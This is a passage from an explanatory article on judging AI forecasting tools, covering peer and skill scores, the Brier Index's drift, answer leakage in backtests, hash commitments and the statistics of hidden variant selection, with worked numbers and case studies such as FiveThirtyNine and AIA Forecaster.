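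Peer scores compare forecasters on the same question, which removes much of the benefit of choosing easy ones. Metaculus takes the log score of a forecast, subtracts the average log score of everyone else's forecasts on that question, and multiplies by 100. Suppose three bots assigned probabilities of 80%, 60% and 40% to the actual outcome. Their peer scores would be about +49, +6 and −55, which add up to zero, as peer scores always do on a question. On an easier question, where the three assigned 99%, 98% and 97%, the best would earn only about 1.5 points.

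Averages of peer scores still reward selective answering. In the spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus found that two bots had averages good enough for the top five, but one had answered only 51 of the 297 questions and the other 137. Metaculus ranks bots by the sum of their peer scores, counting skipped questions as zero, and these two finished 41st and 21st. Under the same rule, manticAI placed fourth with an average of 16.0, ahead of Preseen-Chestnut, which averaged 18.3 but answered about 65 fewer questions.

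A summed score measures participation as well as accuracy. It is a sensible way to award prizes, but a customer judging the quality of a tool's typical answer also needs the average score, its margin of error and the number of questions. A weak bot can also still benefit from skipping questions, since a skipped question scores zero and its expected score for answering is negative.

Adding up scores also rewards unoriginal forecasts. Sempere and Lawsen prove that when a platform adds up Brier scores relative to the other forecasters, submitting the average of the others' forecasts is never worse than leaving the question blank, even for someone who knows nothing about the subject. This is because the average of several forecasts has a squared error no larger than the average of their squared errors. One of the two, then a top-50 forecaster on Metaculus, estimated that a new user could reach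 the top 100 under its older points system within months by copying the community median.

Peer scores also depend on who else takes part. Sempere and Lawsen point out that a forecaster could improve their own relative score by creating puppet accounts that make bad forecasts on the same questions. The other entrants affect scores even when nobody cheats. In spring 2026 Metaculus itself ran 62 of the 173 bots, and if it had run stronger ones, every outside entrant would have scored lower. An average peer score of 15 in one season is therefore not comparable with 15 in another.

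### Choosing the reference for a skill score

A skill score avoids this dependence on the field, but it is only as informative as its reference. Metaculus's baseline score, whose reference on yes-or-no questions is 50%, would give Tool A an average of about 71 points and Tool B about 28, even though Tool A has no skill. Metaculus recommends the baseline score for people who like to forecast on everything, and says most of them will find the flat reference easy to beat.

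The overall base rate is a better reference, but it can also mislead when a record mixes different kinds of question. Suppose a tool answers equal numbers of minister questions and close elections, and always gives 5% on the first kind and 50% on the second. Its forecasts use no information about any particular minister or seat. The overall frequency of Yes is 27.5%, and a forecaster who always said 27.5% would score 0.199. The tool scores 0.149, so it appears to have removed a quarter of the error just by distinguishing the two kinds of question.

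Murphy's 1973 split of the Brier score has the same weakness, because it would count that quarter as discrimination. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, warn that such splits generally suit repeated forecasts of one kind of event, such as rain, and don't readily apply to tournaments with mixed topics. The developer should therefore report a separate skill score for each type of question, measured against that type's base rate, preferably estimated from earlier data.

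Researchers also sort questions by difficulty, which they have to judge without using the outcome. If they define hard questions as those on which most tools did badly, the hard group will contain many surprising outcomes, and any tool that happened to favour those outcomes will look highly skilled. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) sorts questions by how uncertain the tools' average forecast was, which is known before the outcome. It then subtracts the average Brier score on each question from each tool's score before comparing the tools.

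### Difficulty adjustment

Subtracting each question's average works if roughly the same forecasters answered every question. When they did not, a low average may mean an easy question or a strong group. A two-way model estimates both at once:

score of forecaster i on question j = αᵢ + γⱼ + noise.

Here αᵢ is the forecaster's effect and γⱼ is the question's effect, or difficulty. Suppose there are three blocks of questions. Tool X answers the first two and gets Brier scores of 0.04 and 0.20. Tool Y answers the last two and gets 0.16 and 0.30. The raw averages are 0.12 and 0.23, in favour of X. But Y did better by 0.04 on the only block that both answered. In the fitted model, the second block is 0.16 harder than the first, based on X's scores, and the third is 0.14 harder than the second, based on Y's. Y is therefore estimated to be the better forecaster by 0.04.

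The Forecasting Research Institute uses this two-way model for ForecastBench's dataset questions. For market questions on the Tournament leaderboard, it measures difficulty more simply, as the squared error of the market price on the day the forecasts were due. If the price was 70% and the event did not happen, the difficulty is 0.49. A tool that forecast 60% has a squared error of 0.36, so its adjusted score is −0.13. A negative score means the tool did better than the market. On the Baseline leaderboard, where models have no tools for looking up a price, the institute also uses the two-way model for market questions.

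The institute tested its method on simulated forecasters whose true ranking it knew. Dominus reports that the adjusted Brier score had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the true ranking, compared with 0.81 for the peer score, 0.78 for a Brier skill score and 0.64 for the unadjusted Brier score.

The adjustment assumes that a hard question raises every forecaster's squared error by the same amount. Dominus checked this on 423,396 market forecasts and found that when the market's squared error rises by 0.10, the average forecaster's rises by only about 0.067. A forecaster whose questions were hard for the market therefore gets too much credit. The bias was small for the strongest forecasters. For the superforecasters, correcting it would change the adjusted score from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

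When two tools share no questions, comparing them depends on the baseline used to link them. In Murphy's backtest, xAI's Grok 4.20 answered only the first of two batches of 100 market questions, and Lightning Rod's Foresight-32B answered only the second. Murphy's own system answered both. Compared with that system, Grok's Brier score was about 0.007 worse and Foresight's about 0.018 worse, which suggests that Grok is the better forecaster. Compared with the market price, Grok was about 0.007 worse and Foresight about 0.002 worse, which suggests that Foresight is better. Only the gap between Foresight and Murphy's system was statistically significant, so the data cannot establish which tool is better. A leaderboard that gave each tool a single adjusted score would hide this uncertainty.

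### The Brier Index and its drift

In March 2026 the institute changed the number it shows to the public. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, argue that few people can say what a Brier score of 0.086 means, because its units are squared probabilities. They propose

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score).

Epoch AI republishes the results on this scale. A forecaster would get an index of 70 by giving a 70% probability to every event that happened and 30% to every event that did not. The index is not the percentage of forecasts that were right. A forecaster who gave 51% and 49% instead would have been on the right side every time, but would have an index of 51.

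Like the Brier score, the index depends on the questions, and it gives Tool A 78 and Tool B 60. It is also not strictly proper. Kučinskas and colleagues first wrote that it was, and corrected the post after readers objected. On a single question, the index is 100 minus the absolute error in percentage points, which rewards rounding to 0% or 100%. This distortion shrinks quickly as questions are added, and with ten independent questions the best strategy is close to honest reporting. The institute averages the Brier scores before taking the square root, so switching to the index did not affect its rankings.

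The adjustment for difficulty causes a more serious problem for anyone who quotes the index. An adjusted market score can be negative, and a negative number has no square root, so the institute adds the average difficulty of all market questions in the pool before converting the score to an index. That average changes as more questions resolve, so the index can change after someone quotes it.

Thirty-nine superforecasters gave their forecasts once, in July 2024. Of the market questions they forecast, 57 have resolved. On those, their Brier score is 0.0830 and the market's is 0.1003, so their adjusted score is −0.0173. In April 2026 the average difficulty of the question pool was about 0.056, which made their rescaled score 0.039 and their index 80.3. By August 11 the average difficulty had risen by 36.9%, to 0.077, which made their rescaled score 0.060 and their index 75.6. Although nobody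 had changed a forecast, their published index fell 4.7 points in four months because the newly resolved questions were harder for the market.

Everyone on the leaderboard gets the same constant on the same day, so the drift can change how large a lead looks but not who is ahead. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* converted the superforecasters' 80.3 and the best AI's 75.8 back into Brier scores of 0.039 and 0.059, and said that the AI's error was about 50% larger. With the same two adjusted scores and August's constant, the AI's error would have been about 33% larger. Dominus recommends quoting the adjusted score, which does not change with the constant. An article that quotes the index instead should compare only values from the same date.

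### Topics, templates and near-certain questions

Even a perfectly adjusted score is an average over a particular mix of questions, which may be quite unlike the customer's. Paleka and colleagues reproduce a breakdown of 6,402 questions from the original ForecastBench paper. Just over half, 3,220, came from ACLED, a database of armed conflict and protest. Only 335 were about politics and governance, all from prediction platforms. The platforms have their own biases, and half of Polymarket's questions were about sport. The final score reflects a different mix, because it gives market questions as a group the same weight as dataset questions as a group. In the superforecasters' record, each of the 57 resolved market questions therefore counts about nine times as much as each of the 521 dataset questions.

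The dataset questions follow a handful of templates. One is whether a country will have more riots in the 30 days before some date than its 30-day average over the past year. A forecaster can do fairly well on such questions by learning how often each template resolves Yes. Murphy built a baseline that used no language model and simply gave the historical frequency for each source and type of question. It reached a Brier Index of 58.3 on dataset questions, while the best AI system in the comparison reached 62.7. Always answering 50% scores 50, so the frequencies alone provided about two thirds of the best system's improvement over that score.

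The market questions share Tool A's problem. Dominus found that half of them were priced within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. Prices that extreme leave a good forecaster little to add. Good Judgment notes that the results so far are also skewed toward short-term questions, because only resolved questions count.

### Questions that somebody needs answered

Good Judgment mainly objects that decision-makers do not ask this kind of question. Its clients bring it new geopolitical situations and emerging risks on which there is little data. It calls many of ForecastBench's market questions "dataset questions in market clothing", and in July 2026 it gave two examples that the institute had used itself: whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July would be the warmest on record. It adds that developers now know the templates and data sources, which were new to the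 superforecasters in 2024. As a remedy, it proposes a contest on topics nominated by real public and private decision-makers.

Good Judgment sells forecasts on the kinds of questions it says are missing, but the Forecasting Research Institute accepts part of the criticism. The institute wrote in July that market questions are in some ways the better test, since language models may have an advantage at looking up data and base rates. It also announced new dataset questions for autumn 2026, along with questions that ask for a range of values. The objection does not make the existing scores wrong, but it does mean that a foreign ministry should look first at the results on conflict and diplomacy questions, if there are enough of them, and give little weight to a lead that comes from questions about share prices.

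One obstacle to better questions is the work of writing them. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) at the forecasting company FutureSearch argue that software can now do it. In their system, an AI agent with web access reads a text such as a news article and proposes up to seven questions about what might happen next. A second agent writes precise resolution criteria. Other agents then reject questions that are ambiguous, trivial or impossible to check, and a last step removes duplicates.

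The system produced 14,073 draft questions from 2,500 texts and kept 1,499. The largest groups were regulation, American public policy, markets, international security and court cases, which are closer to an agency's concerns than riot counts are. Very few of the questions had near-certain answers. An expert checked 100 of them by hand and found that three should have been annulled. From this, Bosse and colleagues estimate an annulment rate of about 4%, compared with roughly 8% for Metaculus's human-written questions. The software resolved 96 of the 100 correctly. Stronger models also got better Brier scores (0.134 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.179 for Gemini 2.5 Flash), as one would expect if the questions reward ability.

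Other expert forecasters rated the questions lower, accepting about 75% of a sample of 149, calling 17% trivial or uninteresting, and rejecting 8% as flawed. Two of the three annulments happened because the named source did not publish the required figure. Good Judgment reports the same fault in its own trials, where AI systems wrote questions that relied on nonexistent data.

It also matters when the questions are written. Bosse and colleagues generated theirs before the outcomes occurred. Software that generates questions from old news tends to produce ones about things that happened, often in detail that nobody would have thought of beforehand. Paleka and colleagues estimate that this is true of over 90% of the questions in one such dataset, and cite one about whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit.

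Even with automation, somebody still controls the starting texts and the filters, which is a reason for the customer to take over this part of the work. A public agency could start from its own briefing papers, fix the list of questions, and only then ask the competing vendors for forecasts. The expert in Bosse and colleagues' study took an average of 13 minutes per question to check the outcomes by hand, so 300 questions would take about 65 hours.

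## Proving that the forecasts came before the outcomes

A customer who has fixed the questions still needs to know that the tool answered them before anyone knew the outcomes. The best evidence is a forecast submitted to an independent party before the event. On Metaculus and ForecastBench, for example, the organiser receives the forecasts, knows when they arrived and scores them. A dated forecast that the developer published itself is weaker evidence, and a backtest is weaker still.

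FutureSearch's *Backtesting with LLMs* reports that on August 5, 2025, the company's agents forecast the revenue, margins and payouts of every company in the S&P 500. It also reports that a hypothetical portfolio based on those forecasts had gained 26.6% by May 2026, against 16.9% for the index. If the date is right, the agents could not have used later news. But anyone relying on the article alone has to take the company's word for the date, and for when it chose the rules that turned the forecasts into a portfolio. Someone outside the company could confirm both dates if they had held copies of the forecasts and the rules since August 2025.

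### Retroactive reporting

A developer who decides what to report after seeing the outcomes can make a poor tool look excellent, most simply by announcing only the hits. Suppose a tool gives an 80% chance to each of 40 events that really have a 50% chance, and 20 of them happen. Its Brier score over all 40 forecasts is 0.34, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by forecasting 50% every time. If the developer posts only the 20 successes, readers see a score of 0.04.

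A developer can also edit an old forecast on a web page that it controls. If the event happened, changing 30% to 60% cuts the loss from 0.49 to 0.16. Revising a forecast is legitimate if the revision comes before the outcome and has its own date, but revising it after the outcome is cheating. The guest forecaster who moved from 14% to 43% on the Anthropic question did so by March 12, seven weeks before the date in the question.

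Late updates can distort a record even if everyone is honest. Suppose a tool forecasts whether a parliament will pass a budget by June 30. It gives a probability of 60% on June 1 and 99% on June 29, after a majority of members have promised their votes. If the budget passes, the June 1 forecast has a loss of 0.16 and the June 29 forecast a loss of 0.0001. Only the June 1 forecast would have helped somebody making plans in early June.

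The remedy is to set a scoring time in advance, such as noon on June 1, and to score only the forecast that stands at that moment. Any human forecast in the comparison must come from the same moment. FutureSearch's *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting* criticises a 2024 paper by Hsieh and colleagues for comparing human forecasts from April 15 with model forecasts from an unspecified later date, when more information was available. (FutureSearch declares a conflict of interest, since it sells a competing product.)

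### Committing to a forecast with a hash

Some developers don't want rivals or customers to see their forecasts early. They can still prove when they made them by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file. Changing one digit in the file gives a completely different hash, and the calculation is designed so that nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash. The procedure has five steps:

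1. The developer writes a file with the questions, their resolution criteria, the scoring time and the tool's probabilities.
2. It adds a salt, which is a long secret random number. Without one, a rival could guess the contents. A single forecast in whole percentages has only 101 possible values, so the rival could hash all 101 versions of the file and see which one matched.
3. It calculates the hash and, before the scoring time, lodges it with somebody who will date it independently.
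4. After the scoring time, it publishes the file and the salt.
5. Anyone can then calculate the hash again. If it matches, the forecasts have not changed since the developer lodged the hash.

In *Foresight Arena*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) built a forecasting contest around this procedure. Each round has about seven Polymarket questions, and each AI agent posts one hash for its whole list of forecasts on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party can rewrite. After the deadline, the agent reveals its forecasts and salt, and a program on the blockchain checks them against the hash. The contest also stores the market price at the deadline, so that the agent and the market are scored as of the same moment. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov argue that a private organiser could report results selectively because it controls the ledger.

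A hash cannot prove that the developer committed to only one set of forecasts. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible sets of answers, so a developer could submit a hash for each set and later reveal only the correct one. Foresight Arena allows each agent one entry per round, but anyone can register more agents. A developer could also submit a hash for a single file and never reveal the file if the forecasts turn out badly. The rules should set a deadline for revealing the file and a penalty for missing it, such as scoring every forecast in the file as 50%.

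A matching hash also doesn't show how the developer produced the forecasts. A person could have typed them, or the tool could have copied them from a market. The hash doesn't show that the outcome was still unknown when the developer lodged the file either, so the customer has to check this against the news. And it protects only the forecasts, not what the developer writes about them. *Foresight Arena*, for example, says in its introduction that all its numbers come from the blockchain, but in its results section it says that they come from a simulation that uses the names of real models as placeholders.

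### How answers leak into a backtest

Developers use backtests because a live test of a new prompt may take months, while a backtest can give a score the same day. But the developer then has to keep the tool from seeing the answers, which can reach it in several ways.

Sometimes a question's presence in the test gives the answer away. Paleka and colleagues cite a 2021 question on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, which she would have done in 2026. If a tool can detect that it is being backtested in 2025, it can work out that the answer must be No, since a Yes could not have resolved yet. A distant deadline can likewise reveal a Yes. A dataset that Danny Halawi and colleagues published in 2024 includes a question on whether Sudan will experience a civil war before 2036. The dataset contains only questions that had resolved by January 2024, so the answer must be Yes.

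Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in that dataset had resolved early in this way. In another dataset, by Tao and colleagues, at least 10% of the questions were trivial to forecast for anyone who knew that they had resolved. Being given 10% of the answers would lower a tool's Brier score from 0.20 to 0.18. Human forecasters who answered at the time did not have this advantage. The solution is to include a question only if the developer could by now have confirmed every possible outcome, which excludes the questions about the Queen and Sudan.

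Questions that software generates from old news can also hint at what happened later. If a company shut down in early 2025, few later articles mention it, so the software is unlikely to ask about its revenue that autumn, though a forecaster in 2024 could easily have faced that question. Paleka and colleagues found that even weak classifiers, which look for patterns in the wording, were right on over 80% of the yes-or-no questions in one such dataset.

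#### Search engines

Most forecasting tools search the web, and in a backtest the developer usually asks the search engine for pages from before a cutoff date. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested whether such filters keep out later information, using 393 settled Metaculus questions and about 100 pages per question. Google's date filter let through at least one page with a major leak for 71% of the questions, and at least one page that directly revealed the answer for 41%. DuckDuckGo's filter was worse, at 81% and 55%.

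The pages leaked later information in several ways. One page about North Korean missiles dated from 2017, but its owners had kept adding launches through 2023. In a 2016 article, only the sidebar contained later information, a reference to a launch in December 2023. Another page was marked as last updated in 2020 but included Finland's entry into NATO in 2023. Omissions can also leak outcomes. If a timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran runs to 2025 and mentions no war, the tool can infer that there was no war by 2024.

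El Lahib and colleagues then measured the effect on 93 questions for which Google had returned a page with the answer. A model with no search results had a Brier score of 0.244. Clean pages lowered it only to 0.242, while pages with major leaks lowered it to 0.108. A developer who didn't check the pages would have concluded that search had made a nearly useless forecaster excellent. The same language model judged the leaks and made the forecasts, so some errors may be shared, but its judgements about leaks agreed well with those of human annotators.

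The order of search results can also leak information about later events, even if every page is old. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018 and got prominent results about the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only with the pandemic. Later events plausibly caused this ranking, though they can't prove it. Similarly, if Israel attacks Iran, older articles that predicted an attack may attract more readers and rank higher than those that predicted peace.

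#### The model's own memory

Developers state a knowledge cutoff for each model, the date when its training data is supposed to end, to warn users about outdated answers. Paleka and colleagues advise against treating this date as a guarantee. OpenAI gave October 2023 as the cutoff for GPT-4o, but when Paleka and colleagues told the model that its cutoff was November 2023, it described a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on November 15. The answer might have been a guess, since the press was already discussing a November visit in October. It is safer to use only events that happened at least a few months after the stated cutoff, or after the model's release. Even then, the developer has to check the instructions that come with the model, which sometimes contain newer facts.

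Leakage can also distort comparisons between models. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, compared 15 models on settled questions from the prediction market Manifold. The large commercial models led the small ones by 35.8% on the full set, but by only 8.9% on questions that resolved after every model's training cutoff.

Leakage may not explain all of this drop. A newer model also has fresher background knowledge, which is a legitimate advantage. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) shows that this alone can make a model score better before its cutoff than after. A simple before-and-after comparison flagged four of five leading models for leakage, but tests that adjusted for the freshness of their knowledge found no significant leakage.

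### Telling a model to forget

Telling a model to ignore everything it learned after a certain date only partly removes its advantage on questions whose outcomes it may have seen in training. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this instruction in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, using nine models and 477 Metaculus questions. About 200 of the questions had resolved before any of the models' knowledge cutoffs, and the rest resolved after all of them. Without the instruction, the models did much better on the older questions. Telling them to use only knowledge from before January 1, 2023 closed 48% of that gap. The instruction worked worst on politics and geopolitics, where it closed only a third.

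The older questions might have been easier, so Li, Wang and colleagues also compared two models on the same questions from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, had a Brier score of 0.136, compared with 0.204 for GPT-5.1, whose training data stopped in September. On later questions, which neither model could have seen, GPT-5.1 was slightly better. Easier questions therefore can't explain DeepSeek's lead on the late 2024 questions, though its more recent background knowledge may account for part of it.

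Checking the model's explanation for later facts does not solve the problem. Among models trained to reason at length, 98.8% of explanations passed this check, yet the remaining gap was larger for these models than for the others. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) proposes flagging each piece of evidence that may come from after the cutoff and having the model forecast again without it. This can remove leaks that the model writes down, but probably not those that influence its forecast without being written down.

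### The 2024 claim of superhuman forecasting

In September 2024, researchers at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, announced a "superhuman" forecasting bot called FiveThirtyNine, which consisted of GPT-4o, a prompt and a news search. *Superhuman Automated Forecasting* (Phan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) reported a backtest on 177 Metaculus events, in which the bot was 87.7% accurate and the Metaculus crowd was 87.0% accurate. The researchers' technical report gave Brier scores of 0.0934 for the bot and 0.0952 for the crowd.

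The bot gained this narrow lead through a final adjustment. Its original score was 0.0999, worse than the crowd's. The team improved it with Platt scaling, which in its simplest form multiplies the log-odds of every forecast by a constant. A constant greater than 1 moves forecasts further from 50%. With a constant of √3, for example, 70% becomes 81%. The team did not apply the correction to the crowd's forecasts, and FutureSearch suggested that a fair test would have done so.

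The backtest relied on GPT-4o's stated cutoff and on date-limited search, and critics soon found problems with both. One question was whether Israel would attack Iran before May 1, 2024. In *AI forecasting bots incoming*, a LessWrong forum discussion of the announcement, a commenter describes searching Google for "Israel attack on Iran" with a cutoff of October 1, 2023. The top result was dated August 2022 but included updates from April 19, 2024. The commenter later found that the bot's code looked for the date a page was last updated, but doubted that those dates were reliable. Halawi pointed out that GPT-4o could state that Mike Johnson had become Speaker of the House of Representatives in late October 2023, which was the answer to one of the Metaculus questions.

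Halawi then ran the team's code on 324 other questions, all of which opened after November 2023. The bot scored 0.195 and the crowd 0.141. The crowd also did worse than in the original test, so the new questions were probably harder, but the bot went from leading the crowd by 0.002 to trailing it by 0.054. This informal replication doesn't show how much of the original result came from leakage, but it was strong evidence against the claim. Metaculus invited the team to enter its live tournament and offered to pay for the model. In early 2025, teams of top human forecasters were still beating the bots on Metaculus's live questions.

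### The AIA Forecaster's backtest and live test

A year later, a team at the investment firm Bridgewater made a more careful case for parity with superforecasters. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, describe a tool that runs ten agents on each question. Another agent then looks for disagreements among them and searches for facts to settle these. The team tested it on settled questions and on a small set of live ones:

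| Test | Forecasts scored | AIA Forecaster's Brier score | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backtest, original ForecastBench set | 498 | 0.1076 | Superforecasters, 0.1110 |
| Backtest, updated ForecastBench set | 602 | 0.1099 | Superforecasters, 0.1152 |
| Backtest, heavily traded markets | 1,610 | 0.1258 | Market price, 0.1106 |
| Live test, August 2025 | 64 | 0.1002 | Market price, 0.1111 |

The tool's leads over the superforecasters were too small to be statistically significant. They also depended on Platt scaling, since the plain average of the tool's runs scored 0.1140 on the original ForecastBench set. But Alur and colleagues also rescaled the superforecasters' forecasts, and the tool stayed ahead even with the scaling constant that gave the superforecasters their best score.

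The team also tried to measure leakage by having a language model look for later information in the search results. They checked 502 of the model's verdicts by hand and found that it had caught 16 leaks and missed 9. They estimate that 1.65% of all search results contained a leak. The share of questions affected could be much higher, because the tool may read many results for one question. If it read 50, and leaks were independent of each other, 56% of the questions would have at least one leak.

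The leaks that the checker caught seem to have had little effect on the score. In a version of the tool without its final adjustments, the Brier score was 0.1159. Removing every suspicious response raised it to 0.1161, and instead assuming a forecast of 50% for every question with five or more suspicious responses raised it to 0.1166. These tests cannot rule out an effect from leaks that the checker missed.

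For the live test, the team ran the tool every night from August 15 to 21, 2025, on 250 open markets. They kept it away from the main prediction-market sites so that it could not copy human forecasts. Of the 250 markets, 64 had closed by August 26. The tool scored slightly better than the market on these but clearly worse in the much larger backtest, which suggests that 64 results are too few to show which is more accurate.

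The live test makes it unlikely that leakage explains all of the tool's skill, because nobody knew the outcomes yet. But the test included no superforecasters, so it could not confirm the claim that the tool matches them. It also covered only markets that closed within days. And since Bridgewater ran the test itself and published the results afterwards, readers have to trust the company about when the forecasts were made.

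### Freezing the past

Developers can reduce search leaks with more filters. Murphy uses a date filter, a language model that rejects pages containing information from after the cutoff, data tools that stop at the cutoff, and a block on sites that publish the answers. But filtering can also make a tool look more accurate than it is. If an article pointed to the wrong outcome in March and its publisher corrected it in June, the filter discards the whole article. The tool then never sees the evidence that would have misled it in March.

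Saving the pages before the outcome is safer. FutureSearch collects 10,000 to 20,000 web pages for each question at the time of the forecast and later lets its agents search only that collection. Its first set had about 150 questions and 1.5 million pages. However, according to El Lahib and colleagues, the system still used live Google searches to rank the saved pages, so later events could influence which ones the agents saw first.

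*Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) uses a frozen archive of 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments from January 2024 to January 2026. For each of 216 settled Polymarket questions, the archive returns only posts from before that question's cutoff. All nine models tested were older than the events, so they could not have memorized the outcomes. Searching the archive improved the Brier scores of eight models, and the best score fell from 0.214 without search to 0.179 with it. But search made the models less accurate on entertainment questions, most of which asked whether a song would top the Billboard chart. The models treated fans' enthusiasm as evidence that a song would reach number one, although most songs never do.

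The outcomes still influenced Hindcast's choice of questions. Ye and colleagues kept a question only if an automated check found that posts in the archive strongly supported the outcome that had occurred. They also chose roughly equal numbers of questions that resolved Yes and No, although 83% of the original questions had resolved No. The benefit of search could therefore be quite different on ordinary questions.

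### When a backtest is useful

A backtest is a good way for a developer to compare two versions of a tool if it uses frozen pages and recent questions. On the live web the comparison is risky, because the version that searches better will also find more leaked outcomes. FutureSearch relies on backtests during development but tells readers not to treat a benchmark as a reason to trust a forecast's accuracy. It also notes that a backtest on events from more than a year ago requires an older, weaker model, because the training data of current models may include the outcomes.

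A bad backtest is more informative to a customer than a good one. Leaked outcomes usually raise a tool's score, so a tool that trails the experts even on settled questions will probably trail them on live ones, unless the developer has since improved it. A good backtest could reflect skill, leakage or the developer's choice of the best of many runs. It is a reason to run a live trial, in which the customer chooses the questions and receives the forecasts before a fixed scoring time.

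## Counting the attempts that were not reported

A live trial rules out leakage because every forecast comes before its outcome, but a developer can still enter several versions of a tool and advertise only the best. Even if every score is correct, the record misleads readers because they don't know about the other versions.

### The lucky score of the best variant

Suppose a developer enters 20 variants of a tool in the same tournament. They use different prompts but are equally skilled, each with an expected Brier score of 0.16. Luck gives each score a standard error of 0.01, so about two thirds of the scores fall between 0.15 and 0.17. If each variant's luck is independent, the best of the 20 will on average beat its expected score by 1.87 standard errors, scoring about 0.141. The developer can then announce an improvement of 0.019 that is due entirely to luck. That is more than five times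 the AIA Forecaster's lead over the superforecasters in its first backtest.

A single variant has only a 2.3% chance of scoring at least two standard errors better than its true skill, but there is a 37% chance that at least one of the 20 variants will.

Variants of the same tool are rarely independent, however. They often share a model and a search engine, and a surprising event makes all their scores worse together. Shared luck doesn't help the developer pick a flattering score, because it moves every variant by the same amount. If every pair of scores has correlation ρ, then

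average luck of the best variant = standard error × √(1 − ρ) × m,

where m is the average maximum of that many independent draws from a standard normal distribution. With a standard error of 0.01, the best variant's Brier score is too good by the following amounts:

| Variants entered | Independent | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.012 | 0.008 | 0.004 |
| 20 | 0.019 | 0.013 | 0.006 |
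| 100 | 0.025 | 0.018 | 0.008 |

Real variants differ in skill, and picking the best scorer is a sensible way to develop a tool. Suppose the true scores of 20 variants have a standard deviation of 0.01, and luck adds independent variation with the same standard deviation. The best scorer will then lead the average variant by about 0.026, half of it from skill and half from luck. The developer has probably picked a good variant, but its published score is about 0.013 too good.

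### How many hidden attempts a lead can survive

A customer usually can't find out how many variants the developer tried, but can calculate how many it would take for luck to explain the lead. Suppose a tool beats a fixed benchmark by two standard errors. If the developer tried three independent variants, all exactly as good as the benchmark, the chance that at least one would lead by that much exceeds 5%. For a lead of three standard errors, it would take 38 variants for the chance to exceed 5%.

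Yang and Chen, in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026), extend this calculation to correlated variants. They start from a documented case in which Meta privately tested 27 variants of Llama 4 on Arena, a leaderboard where users vote between two chatbots' answers, and released the best. Their method takes the published lead over a rival and an assumed minimum correlation between the hidden variants, and calculates the largest number of variants for which the lead is still evidence that at least one of them beats the rival. They use the minimum correlation because even one unusual variant among near-copies gives the developer another chance of a lucky score.

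An entry that was the only attempt needs a lead of 1.64 standard errors to pass a one-sided test at the 5% level. In one of Yang and Chen's scenarios, the best of 27 variants needs a lead of 2.68 standard errors if the correlation between variants is at least 0.56, and 2.31 if it is at least 0.86. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% equally among the attempts, requires 2.90 and works for any correlation. Across the scenarios, 27 correlated variants needed the same threshold as 5 to 19 independent ones.

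Yang and Chen then examined the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models by their average accuracy on six sets of questions. They tested 394 claims that a model was better than the next one down from another provider. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors. Only three claims passed without a correction for hidden variants, so correcting for them could change the result for only those three. One of the three still passed after a Bonferroni correction for 27 assumed variants. The top-ranked model's lead of 2.61 standard errors could still pass with 17 hidden variants if their correlation was at least 0.56, or with eight after Yang and Chen allowed for errors in their estimates. The third-ranked model's lead could not pass with three.

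None of this shows that any provider hid its attempts, and multiple public entries are normal. The leaderboard's history contains 10,019 submissions from 1,663 organisations, 68% of which submitted at least two models.

The method should also work for forecasting, but the correlation to assume between variants' scores depends on whether they answer the same questions. On Arena, each variant takes part in different contests, and Yang and Chen found almost no correlation between the scores of models from the same provider. Each extra variant therefore gives the developer nearly a full extra chance at a lucky score. Variants in the same ForecastBench round answer the same questions, so they share much of their luck. Their luck is closer to independent if the developer enters them in different rounds.

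The correlation between variants also has to be calculated from the published score. In one family of models that Yang and Chen trained, the correlation was 0.90 across all questions pooled but only 0.46 for the final score. The final score gave equal weight to two tests, and the smaller test, with 1,319 questions, produced 91% of the score's random variation. ForecastBench has a similar imbalance because the superforecasters' 57 market questions count as much as their 521 dataset questions. If luck varies equally on every question, the market questions produce about 90% of the random variation in the overall score. Two variants could therefore agree on almost every dataset question and still give their developer two fairly separate chances of a lucky result.

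The method assumes that the developer fixed the set of variants before seeing any results. It doesn't cover a developer who looks at the scores, writes a better prompt and tries again. In a live tournament, this kind of tuning is limited because outcomes take time to arrive, but in a backtest a developer can do it many times a day.

### Testing 527 entries at once

A reader who searches a long leaderboard for impressive entries also tends to pick lucky ones, even if nobody has hidden anything. Dominus tested whether each of 527 ForecastBench entries was more accurate than the market price. For an entry exactly as accurate as the market, a 95% confidence interval has a 2.5% chance of lying entirely on the better side. If all 527 entries were only as accurate as the market, about 13 would look better than it by luck.

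The market was clearly more accurate than 437 of the entries, which left 90 that might have been equally accurate. Luck alone would make about two of those 90 look better than the market. The two that did were an entry from Cassi AI and the superforecasters' median forecast.

Dominus therefore applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to limit the expected share of false discoveries to 5%. The procedure sorts the entries by p-value, the probability of a result at least that good if the entry has no real advantage. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/527, the second smallest with twice that, and so on. Every result up to the last one below its threshold counts as significant. Cassi's p-value was 0.004, against a threshold of about 0.0001, and the superforecasters' was 0.017, against about 0.0002. The procedure found no entry significantly better than the market and 442 significantly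 worse.

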